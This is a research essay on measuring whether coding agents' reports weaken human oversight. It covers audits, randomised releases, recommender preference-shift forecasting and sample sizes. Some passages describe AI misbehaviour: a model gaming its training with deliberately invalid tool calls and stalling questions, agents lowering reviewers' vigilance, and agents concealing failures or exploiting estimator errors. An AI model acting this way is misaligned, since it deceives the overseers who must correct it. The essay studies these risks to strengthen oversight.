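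*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when developers objected to something an agent had done. It found 16,118 such moments, only 9% of which had a visible resolution. Developers who quietly fixed a small bug themselves left no record of it in the conversation, while those whose agent ignored an instruction were more likely to complain. The records therefore undercount small coding errors more than broken instructions. If an agent's reports led people to repair its mistakes silently instead of objecting, the agent would appear to need less correction.

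Merge records often don't show whether anyone looked at the change. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79% of agents' pull requests in one dataset and 49% in another were merged without a comment or review from anyone else.

### Several explanations for the same figures

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code provides the best-known figures on how people oversee a coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted about 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The study also reported the drop mentioned earlier, from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff between August and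 December 2025.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but each figure has other explanations.

| Figure | Possible explanations | Data that would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| More interruptions per turn | Closer monitoring; longer turns; harder tasks; less interventionist users leaving | Interruptions per action; task difficulty; the same users followed from their first session |
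| More automatic approval | Justified trust; reassuring reports; tiredness with prompts; a one-off change of settings | When each user changed the setting and what they had just seen; randomly assigned default settings |
| Fewer interventions per session | Fewer mistakes; less attention; persuasive reports; easier tasks | Audits for missed mistakes; old and new versions on the same tasks; neutral reports for a random share of sessions |

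Longer turns could account for the whole rise in interruptions. A user who stops the agent once in every 200 actions will interrupt about 5% of turns that last 10 actions and about 9% of turns that last 18, with no change in vigilance per action. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's classification, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, stopped the agent because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and had received enough help in 7%.

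A change in the mix of tasks can also change the overall interruption rate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Suppose users interrupt 12% of turns when fixing code and 5% otherwise, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. The overall rate would fall from 7.3% to 6.3% without anyone changing how they oversee the agent.

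Newer figures for how often users intervene vary widely with what researchers count. In data up to September 2026, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

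The 97% could mean that nearly all the actions were safe or that people approved them without reading. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the result still makes it hard to treat a high approval rate as evidence of careful review. It doesn't show whether the agent's outputs caused the inattention, because every tester saw the same kind of request.

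### Releasing two versions at random

A company can get a causal estimate from its ordinary records if it controls what each user receives. The simplest way is to give a new version of the agent to a random half of users and compare how often each half corrects the agent.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a test at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages with the improved version. The post doesn't give a margin of error or the share of messages that were dissatisfied before the change. If 3.13% is a relative change, the drop would be about 0.6 percentage points from a starting share of 20%, but only about 0.06 points from a starting share of 2%.

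The new version also responded 10.3% faster, and more of its edits stayed in users' code, so users may have complained less because the work was better or faster rather than because the agent described it differently. Having both versions describe the same code would avoid this problem.

Cursor also trains the model on users' reactions, which gives it an incentive to influence them. Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Both behaviors avoided a bad score without improving the work, so interpreting a fall in complaints about a model trained this way requires an independent check on quality.

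A version test assumes that chance alone decides who gets which version, that the software records both groups equally well, and that users in one group don't affect users in the other. An unexpected split between the groups suggests that one of these assumptions is wrong. If the company planned to divide 100,000 sessions equally but the log contains 51,000 and 49,000, chance is a very unlikely explanation. One version may be crashing before the software records the session. If so, the missing sessions are probably the ones people would have corrected.

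### Staggered releases

Companies often release a new version to one team or group of customers at a time, so those still waiting can serve as a comparison. For example, Team A might get the new version in March and Team B in May.

| Rejection rate | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| Team B | 23% | 20% | −3 points |

Something other than the release, such as a deadline, lowered Team B's rate by 3 points. If it did the same to Team A, the new version accounts for the other 3 points of Team A's drop. This method, difference-in-differences, works even if the teams start at different rates, but it assumes that their rates would have moved in parallel without the release. That assumption is doubtful if the gap between the teams was already widening in December and January. Randomizing the order of release makes the assumption much safer.

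Teams that have already switched are a poor comparison group when the effect grows over time. Suppose the new version lowers Team B's rejection rate by 3 points in May, but the rate for Team A, which switched earlier, also falls by 3 points that month because its reviewers are coming to trust the agent. Comparing the two changes would give an estimated effect of zero, even though the new version is lowering both rates.

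Anthropic's introduction of auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user, was a staggered release of this kind. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after that date, but large enterprises may follow different trends from individuals. They would also need an outcome they can measure in both modes, such as how often people undo the agent's changes. The number of rejected permission requests would be a poor measure, because it would fall automatically when auto mode removed most requests.

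The comparison should include everyone on each plan, whether or not they used the new default. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users among its team and enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests, but these users chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Some companies assign each pull request to the next reviewer in line. If the queue is effectively random, strict and lenient reviewers receive similar requests, so comparing what they approve provides information about borderline cases.

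Suppose each group receives 1,000 requests. Lenient reviewers merge 900, of which 63 later prove flawed. Strict reviewers merge 750, of which 30 prove flawed. The strict group therefore rejected 150 more requests and merged 33 fewer flawed ones, so about 22% of its extra rejections were warranted (33/150).

This estimates how often borderline corrections are warranted, but it doesn't measure the agent's influence. It helps with influence only if the agent's summaries discourage people from rejecting the same borderline requests that lenient reviewers merge. If they do, about 22% of the corrections they prevent would have been warranted.

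Comparing reviewers who always read the summaries with those who ignore them can give a biased estimate of the summaries' influence. Random assignment makes their requests alike, but the reviewers still differ, and those who ignore summaries may be stricter by temperament.

The calculation also assumes that strict reviewers would reject everything lenient ones reject, and that reviewers affect the outcome only by merging or rejecting. The first assumption fails if strict reviewers are more lenient than the others about some kind of request, such as changes to documentation. The second fails if strict reviewers also get the agent to repair code before they merge it. If one group's requests are noticeably larger or riskier, requests probably weren't assigned to reviewers at random.

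### Reweighting logged decisions

The software can also randomise with unequal odds, as long as it records them. Suppose a cautious company usually attaches the agent's summary to routine requests and a neutral report to risky ones. Its log for 1,000 requests looks like this:

| | Chance of getting the agent's summary | Rejected with the summary | Rejected with a neutral report |
|---|---|---|---|
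| 800 routine requests | 90% | 36 of 720 | 8 of 80 |
| 200 risky requests | 20% | 16 of 40 | 80 of 160 |
| All requests | | 52 of 760 (6.8%) | 88 of 240 (36.7%) |

In the raw totals, the rejection rate is 30 percentage points lower when reviewers see the agent's summary, but most of that gap comes from confounding by risk. Reweighting corrects for this by dividing each rejection by the probability that the reviewer would be shown what they were shown. A risky request had only a one-in-five chance of being shown with the summary, so each risky request that was shown with it counts as five.

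- With the summary: 36/0.9 + 16/0.2 = 40 + 80 = 120 rejections per 1,000 requests, or 12%.
- With a neutral report: 8/0.1 + 80/0.8 = 80 + 100 = 180 rejections per 1,000 requests, or 18%.

The estimated influence is −6 points. In general,

influence = (1/n) × Σ [A·Y/e − (1 − A)·Y/(1 − e)]

Here n is the number of requests, A is 1 if the request came with the agent's summary and 0 otherwise, Y is 1 if the reviewer rejected the request, and e is the probability that the request came with the summary.

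The same log can also be used to evaluate a rule the company never tried. If every routine request came with the agent's summary and every risky one with a neutral report, reviewers would reject 36/0.9 + 80/0.8 = 140 requests per 1,000, or 14%.

Reweighting assumes that the recorded probabilities are correct and that every kind of request had some chance of getting each report. As a check, the company can add up the weights of the 760 requests with summaries. The total should be close to 1,000, the number of all requests, and here it is 720/0.9 + 40/0.2 = 1,000. A total far from 1,000 would suggest that the software didn't follow the recorded probabilities. Very large weights are also a warning sign, because a few unusual decisions can then dominate the result.

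Researchers who don't control the software have to estimate the probabilities. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) did this for a GitHub tool that wrote descriptions when developers asked for them. Projects merged 84% of the 18,256 pull requests with AI-written descriptions and 71% of 54,188 others. After weighting, Xiao and colleagues reported that a merge was 1.57 times as likely with the tool. This is presumably an odds ratio, since 1.57 times 71% is more than 100%.

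Estimated probabilities can account only for recorded characteristics. Developers who requested a description may have been more conscientious in ways the data didn't capture. Seven of the 146 projects also had no pull requests made without the tool, so weighting couldn't provide a comparison within those projects.

### Missing outcomes and random audits

All these designs can estimate influence on corrections in general, but the selective labels problem makes it harder to estimate influence on warranted corrections. If a company examines only rejected requests, it knows only about the flaws that reviewers caught. It will conclude that reviewers catch 100% of flaws whatever they read, and that the agent has no influence on warranted corrections.

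Examining only suspicious cases is not much better. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. An agent or automatic check had flagged a problem in only 31% of those runs.

Flagging can also distort comparisons between groups. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Suppose the systems had flagged 1% of manual-approval sessions but 3% of auto-mode sessions. There would then be 6.3 flagged, harmful sessions for every 10,000 manual-approval sessions and 7.2 for every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. The published percentages don't rule this out, because they don't account for how often each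 kind of session was flagged.

A random audit fixes the problem by examining cases whether or not anyone suspects them. Suppose the company randomly attaches a neutral report to 5,000 requests and the agent's summary to another 5,000. Engineers who don't know what the reviewers read or decided then audit a random 10% of merged requests and a random 20% of rejected ones.

| | Neutral report | Agent's summary |
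|---|---|---|
| Requests merged | 4,000 | 4,250 |
| Flaws found in audited merges | 12 of 400 | 20 of 425 |
| Estimated flawed merges | 120 | 200 |
| Requests rejected | 1,000 | 750 |
| Flaws found in audited rejections | 56 of 200 | 40 of 150 |
| Estimated flawed rejections | 280 | 200 |
| Share of flawed requests rejected | 280 of 400 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The estimated influence on warranted corrections is −20 points. The audit can also be checked. Because the company assigned the reports at random, both groups should contain about the same number of flawed requests, and they do.

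Auditing all 1,175 requests at an hour each would take one engineer about seven months. Even then, the estimate of 80 additional flawed merges rests on finding 20 flaws instead of 12, and its 95% interval runs from about 20 fewer to 180 more. Auditing risky requests more often gives a more precise estimate for the same effort, provided the company weights each flaw it finds by the inverse of the probability of auditing that request. If a tenth of the merged requests contained three-quarters of the flaws, splitting the audits evenly between that tenth and the rest would shrink the margin of error on flawed merges by about a quarter.

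Auditors overlook flaws too. The company can plant some to measure how many they find. If they find eight out of ten, it should divide its estimates by 0.8, assuming the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as real ones. Interrupted runs need a different audit, because nobody knows how they would have ended. Engineers can let a copy of the agent finish the task in an isolated environment, although this adds computing costs and the copy may not do what the original would have done.

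Audits can't cover sessions that the software never recorded, but researchers can calculate how much the missing data might matter. Baumann and colleagues gave their recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions had gone unrecorded because users abandoned them, and each deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9. If 30% had, it would be 51.2.

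## Forecasting gradual influence with methods from recommender systems

Suppose each week of reading the agent's summaries makes reviewers one percentage point less likely to reject a flawed pull request. An afternoon's experiment would not detect the change, but after six months reviewers would fail to reject 26 more of every hundred flawed pull requests. Deployment records would show the change only after the flawed code had gone live. A company about to release a new version of its agent would rather have a forecast.

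Researchers who study recommender systems have been working on such forecasts for years. A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person, and it usually learns from what people click. If what it shows also changes what people like, it is slowly changing the people whose clicks measure its success. A coding agent is in the same position if the company trains or selects it on reviewers' decisions.

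### Predicting how people will change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate, before releasing a recommender, how it would change people's preferences. The method uses a log of past slates (the lists of items offered) and the item each person chose from them.

Preferences don't appear in a log, so the method needs a choice model, an assumption about how preferences turn into clicks. Carroll and colleagues write a person's preferences at time t as a vector u_t and an item as a vector x. The value of the item to that person is x^T u_t, which is larger the better the two match. People usually pick what they value most, but not always:

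P(x | slate, u_t) ∝ (share of the slate made up of x) × exp(β x^T u_t)

β sets how predictable the person's choices are. A neural network takes the person's history of slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. Combined with the choice model, this distribution predicts their next click. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the real clicks, and the network thereby learns how preferences tend to change after particular slates.

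The researchers forecast the effect of a new recommender by letting it interact with this model. The network predicts a person's preferences, the new recommender offers a slate, and the program draws a simulated choice and adds it to the history. Repeating the cycle produces one possible future, and averaging over many futures gives the forecast.

Earlier recommenders may already have changed the people in the log, so a forecast that starts from today can miss part of the effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore also train a network to infer people's original preferences from their later choices. The simulation can then start from each person's first day, with a different recommender in place.

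The forecast still doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are prepared to trust, rather than defining which changes are bad. The crudest is no change, which means comparing people with their initial preferences. Another is the natural shift, meaning how people would have changed without the recommender's steering. Ideally, this would be how someone would change if they could see and digest all the content there is. Since nobody can, they use a recommender that picks content at random as a stand-in.

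The distance between the forecast and a safe shift is

D = Σ_t E[x_t^T u_t − x_t^T u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the person picks under the new recommender, u_t is what they prefer by then, and u_t^safe is what they would have preferred under the safe shift. The distance is large when people enjoy what they pick but would not have enjoyed it under the safe shift.

In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences. If a user starts at 130° and the recommender moves them to 270°, an item at 270° is worth 1 to them. With their initial preferences it would have been worth cos 140° = −0.77, so choosing it adds 1.77 to the distance. If the recommender had moved them only to 140°, choosing an item at 140° would have added 0.015.

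### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested these methods on simulated users because a real person's true preferences can't be observed to check an estimate. They generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each and trained the model on 7,500 of them. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. Their choices were also more predictable in two regions of the circle, around 80° and especially around 270°, so a recommender could benefit from moving them there.

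A short-sighted recommender, trained only to get the next click, pushed users some way towards 270°. One trained over a long horizon pushed them much harder. With random recommendations, users drifted the other way. The table gives the total value of the items users picked, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Combined score |
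|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, so a company that looked only at engagement would choose it. But the items it led users to pick had negative value when judged by the users' initial or natural preferences.

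The penalty subtracts both distances from engagement. With the weights Carroll and colleagues used, this amounts to training the recommender on the combined score, so its score of 16.05 is partly a sign that the training worked. Better evidence is that the simulated users' preferences stayed visibly closer to their initial and natural ones. Engagement was 30% lower with the penalty (5.28 rather than 7.49), a loss the paper describes as slight.

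Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environment to reward manipulation, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. Their logs were also more helpful than those most companies keep. Half came from a recommender that showed an even mixture of content 80% of the time, so the logs included plenty of behaviour close to the natural baseline the model had to predict.

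### Drift without an incentive

The short-sighted recommender changed its users even though its training gave it no credit for later clicks. An older simulation, from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), helps explain how this happens and how an apparently harmless training process can make it worse. Krueger and colleagues pointed out that a system can become more accurate at predicting clicks either by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict.

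Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which people grew more interested in any topic the recommender showed them, and those who liked what they saw visited more often. Each recommender learned only to predict the next click. The researchers then added population-based training, which ran 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and by a larger amount, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user typically dominated the service. The extra change in interests appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

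Each recommender in this simulation optimised only for the next click, but selection between recommenders favoured those whose users had become predictable. A software company could accidentally create the same kind of selection. Even if it never trains its agent on merge decisions, keeping the version reviewers reject least will favour versions that make reviewers less demanding, as well as versions that write better code.

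Krueger and colleagues tried to stop this by constantly moving recommenders between groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but not in the news service. When Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation, swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. Their path-specific objective, which scored recommenders as if they had not affected users' interests, reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy. Interests still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users come to like whatever they see.

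A forecast for overseers has to include any leniency they develop just from working with the agent, even if the agent gains nothing from it.

### What happens on real feeds

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a trade-off between simulations, which can cover years but depend on their assumptions, and field studies, which observe real people but usually for a short time and within limits set by the platform. Several recent field experiments give an idea of how fast and how far real feeds change people. They mostly concern political attitudes, and none measured whether people corrected the recommender.

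The changes tend to be small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to rearrange the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans, comparing five alternative rankings with the platforms' own for six months. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between political parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32.

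The timing of measurement also matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much hostile political content 1,256 people saw on X over ten days. Seeing less of it warmed feelings towards the other party by 2.11 degrees, and seeing more cooled them by 2.48. People who saw less also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale in surveys shown within the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. A reviewer's irritation or relief on reading a summary might fade just as quickly, while a change in their standards might last. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, which suggests that a study of overseers should last at least that long.

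Some effects persist after exposure ends. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

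| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on led people to follow conservative activists, and people whose algorithm was switched off kept following the same accounts as before. This probably explains much of the asymmetry, although people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways that Gauthier and colleagues couldn't measure. Similarly, if a software company takes the agent's summaries away from experienced reviewers for a few weeks, they won't become equivalent to held-out reviewers, because they may keep the habits, shortcuts and review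 guidelines they developed while reading the summaries.

A random baseline is not fully neutral, because showing people random posts also changes how they use a platform. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which replaced the ranking algorithm with random posts for 2 million users and kept it for another 6 million. This is close to a real version of the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated. Over a month, users shown random posts saw 27% fewer posts attacking minorities, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform, and the most affected users moved to other apps. Users also became 18% more likely to share a hateful post when they saw one. A survey of more than 8,000 people found no difference in political attitudes and could have detected a change of about five percentage points.

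Random posts also increased exposure to hateful content for the people who had previously seen the least of it. They saw about 13 hateful posts instead of 10, because a random feed reflects what is on the platform, not what they would have looked for. So Kalra measured how people respond to a worse product rather than how they would have behaved without anyone steering them.

An experiment can change the system it measures. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform that reminded people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign. Users' responses had revealed demand for the promoted content, and the recommender, which was still learning, adjusted to supply it. If a company keeps training its coding agent on reviewers' decisions during a study, planted flaws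 and neutral reports could change the agent in a similar way. This is another reason to keep a study's results out of training.

### From preferences to readiness to correct

To apply the method to overseers, researchers replace preferences with readiness to correct, meaning how easily a reviewer decides that a problem justifies action.

| In a recommender system | For the coding agent |
|---|---|
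| Slate of items | Code, summary and progress reports |
| Click | Decision to merge, reject or interrupt |
| Preferences | Readiness to correct |
| New recommender | New version of the agent |
| Random recommender | Neutral reports, for want of an exact equivalent |

The choice model needs only two possible outcomes. A simple one is

P(reject) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + r_t)))

where s is how serious the request's problems are and r_t is the reviewer's readiness at time t. A model trained on past reviews would predict how r_t changes with what the reviewer has read. Researchers could then simulate six months with the new agent and six months with neutral reports, and compare how often reviewers would reject the same set of flawed requests at each stage. A forecast might look like this.

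| Rejections per 100 flawed requests | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summaries | 60 | 50 | 42 |
| Neutral reports | 60 | 57 | 55 |
| Difference | 0 | −7 | −13 |

After six months, reviewers would reject 18 fewer flawed requests than at the start. Five of those 18 would have gone through even without the summaries, perhaps because reviewers tire of the job, so the forecast influence of the summaries is −13 points.

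Several assumptions that hold for recommenders fail here, most obviously about scale. Carroll and colleagues trained on thousands of users and could have generated more, while the company may have only 60 reviewers, who also influence each other. Thousands of decisions by 60 people show a lot about those people but little about how a newcomer would change. Language models could simulate additional reviewers. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a service that offered only action and horror films, and tended to rate those genres more highly after about 20 pages. Real people show a similar effect, but reproducing a known pattern is much easier than predicting how experienced engineers will respond to a new agent.

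Corrections are also rarer and less informative than clicks. People reveal something about their taste each time they pick a film from a long list, but a reviewer who merges a sound request reveals almost nothing about how they would treat a flawed one. If a manager has never shut an agent down, there are no examples of the most important decision to learn from. It may therefore be feasible to forecast rejections but not shutdowns.

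A more basic problem is that different explanations can fit the same log. In the formula, only the sum s + r_t affects the decision, so a fall in rejections could mean that the code has fewer problems or that reviewers have become more lenient. Carroll and colleagues face a milder version of this problem, since different preferences can produce the same choices, but they know what each item contains. The company can partly solve the problem by giving reviewers planted flaws of the same known difficulty every month. Since s then stays constant, changes in how often reviewers catch those flaws reflect changes in the reviewers.

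The forecast also depends on how reviewers will respond to summaries not yet written. A model trained on one agent's plain summaries has no basis for predicting the effect of a new agent's much more persuasive ones. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will come from many different recommenders. A company can make its logs more varied by randomly assigning different versions and kinds of report, as long as it records who saw what.

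No amount of variety will settle what the natural baseline should be. Initial readiness is easy to define, but it counts all learning as influence. If the agent becomes more reliable, reviewers should become less suspicious of it, and this baseline would flag their justified trust as a problem. Neutral reports are better for most purposes because they let reviewers learn about the improvement from another source. But reviewers would still work with the agent's code every day. If an unbroken run of good code makes them careless, it will do so in both simulations, and the difference between them won't show it. Detecting that effect would require a third simulation in which reviewers check only code written by people, and it is debatable whether that counts as the natural course of events at a company where agents write most of the code.

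The company should test the method before relying on it. It could randomly assign reviewers to read either neutral reports or the agent's summaries, train the model on the first three months of data, and forecast the next three months for each group. If the forecast difference between the groups is close to the actual difference, the company has some reason to trust a forecast for the following six months. Matching the overall rejection rate isn't enough, as with simulated reviewers.

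### Using the estimate as a training penalty

Once a company can estimate an agent's influence, it could penalise that influence during training. Unlike removing the incentive to influence people, this would also cover side effects. An agent that makes reviewers careless without gaining anything from it would still be penalised.

In the earlier example, the agent earned an average of 0.8 for plain summaries and 0.9 for glossy ones. Suppose plain summaries have no influence compared with a neutral report, glossy ones lower the probability of rejection by 0.1, and the penalty is twice the estimated influence. If the estimate is accurate, glossy summaries now earn 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the agent does better with plain ones. But if the estimator puts the influence of glossy summaries at only 0.04, they earn 0.82, and the agent goes back to writing them.

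This can happen even if the estimator is good on average. Imagine 20 styles of summary that all lower the rejection rate by 10 points, and an estimator whose errors are typically about 4 points in either direction. The style with the smallest estimated influence will, on average, appear to lower rejections by only about 2.5 points. Training that selects for low estimates will select that style, even though it influences reviewers as much as the others do. Real training tries far more than 20 possibilities, so it is more likely to select one whose influence is badly underestimated.

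Carroll and colleagues' results show signs of this problem. The researchers also trained recommenders entirely on the learned user model, then compared the model's evaluations with the simulated users' true preferences.

| Long-horizon recommender | True combined score | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained on the model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
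| Penalty, trained on the users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalty, trained on the model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The model correctly ranked both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones. But it overestimated the worst recommender by the most, giving it more than twice its true score. Nearly all of that error came from judging users' choices by their natural preferences, where the model estimated a value of +1.48 and the true value was −1.83. The model also ranked the penalised recommender trained on the model above the one trained on the users, when the one trained on the users was better. That difference is small and could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if training had begun to exploit the model's mistakes.

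Even a perfect estimate could produce the wrong behaviour if the company penalises the wrong thing. An agent that loses reward for any change in reviewers' readiness has a reason to keep quiet about a serious failure, because admitting it would make them stricter. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The former is often better, they argue, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. Penalising only reductions in readiness would let the agent report its failures, but it would also punish honest reassurance. Penalising the agent for preventing warranted corrections comes closest to what the company wants, but it requires reliably judging whether correction is warranted in every training case, and the agent could learn to exploit errors in those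 judgements.

Using the forecast as a warning before release is safer than making it part of the agent's reward, because the agent then never trains against the estimator. Carroll and colleagues also suggest this use, with designers investigating any recommender whose forecast differs greatly from the safe shifts. But a company that discards version after version until one passes is still selecting for the estimator's mistakes, only more slowly, so it should limit how many attempts it makes and confirm the result in a randomised experiment with real reviewers. If the company trains on a penalty, it needs that experiment even more, and must keep the experiment's results out of both training and the estimator. Otherwise, it will have no independent way to tell whether the agent has stopped influencing its reviewers or has only learned to influence them in ways the estimator doesn't detect.

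## How much data an estimate needs, and what no amount of data can show

A randomised experiment with real reviewers is informative only if it is large enough, and the software company's 60 reviewers may be too few. Influence is hardest to measure when corrections are rare, because most decisions are then the same whatever the overseer has read.

### Sample size for two correction rates

Suppose developers interrupt 5% of the coding agent's runs when they read neutral progress reports, and the company wants to know whether the agent's own reports lower this to 4%. It must first choose the error rates it will accept. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) describe the usual choices in *Statistical primer*. The significance level, often 5%, is the probability of finding an influence when there is none. The power, often 80%, is the probability of detecting an influence of a given size if it exists.

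Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β})² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of decisions in each group, p₀ and p₁ are the two correction rates, α is the significance level and 1 − β is the power. The z terms come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual choices. For a fall from 5% to 4%,

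n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

The company therefore needs about 6,700 runs with each kind of report. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample, as Hickey and colleagues point out.

The starting rate matters too. In each row below, the agent's reports prevent some share of corrections.

| Correction rate, neutral report | Correction rate, agent's report | Decisions needed per group |
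|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1,400 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

The first two rows both show a fall of one-fifth, but the rarer correction needs almost five times as many decisions. The last row is the earlier example of an agent whose reports halve the chance of a shutdown. Few companies will ever make 47,000 separate decisions about whether to shut a system down.

A study of this size is also better at detecting an influence than at measuring its size. If the company finds a fall of exactly one point with 6,700 runs per group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. Naqvi and colleagues recommend choosing the interval's width in advance when the aim is to estimate an effect's size. Estimating the fall to within a quarter of a point would take about 53,000 runs per group.

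### Why more cases per overseer soon stop helping

The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but one developer's decisions resemble each other because some developers interrupt often and others almost never. If the company randomises developers, so that each one always sees the same kind of report, a few who interrupt often may land in one group by chance and distort the comparison.

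Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intracluster correlation, ρ, the share of total variation that comes from differences between people (or other clusters, such as hospitals). A value of 0 means that developers don't differ. When the average interruption rate is 5%, a ρ of 0.1 means that developers' individual rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so most developers hardly ever interrupt and a few do so often.

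If each developer makes m decisions, the company has to multiply its sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 runs per developer and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so each group needs about 39,800 runs from about 796 developers. Adding runs per developer reduces the number of developers needed, but not by much.

| Runs per developer | Design effect | Developers per group | Runs per group |
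|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6,742 | 6,742 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1,281 | 12,800 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 796 | 39,800 |
| 200 | 20.9 | 705 | 141,000 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 680 | 680,000 |

More runs give a more precise picture of each developer, but they don't show how other developers behave. Fifty runs watched by one developer are worth about 8.5 independent runs (50/5.9), and no number of runs watched by that developer is worth more than 1/ρ = 10. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that the number of clusters in each group must exceed n × ρ, where n is the sample size needed if decisions were independent. Here that is 6,742 × 0.1, or about 674 developers in each group. With fewer, the study can't reach 80% power, however many runs each developer watches.

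The paper's example is a trial of breastfeeding support with 20 teams of midwives in each group. Detecting a rise in the breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50% would take 385 women per group if their outcomes were independent. Estimates of ρ from similar trials ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. At 0.005, the check gives a minimum of 1.9 teams per group, so 20 are enough. At 0.07, the minimum is 27, so 20 are too few however many women each team recruits. The company should therefore estimate ρ from its old records before it plans a trial.

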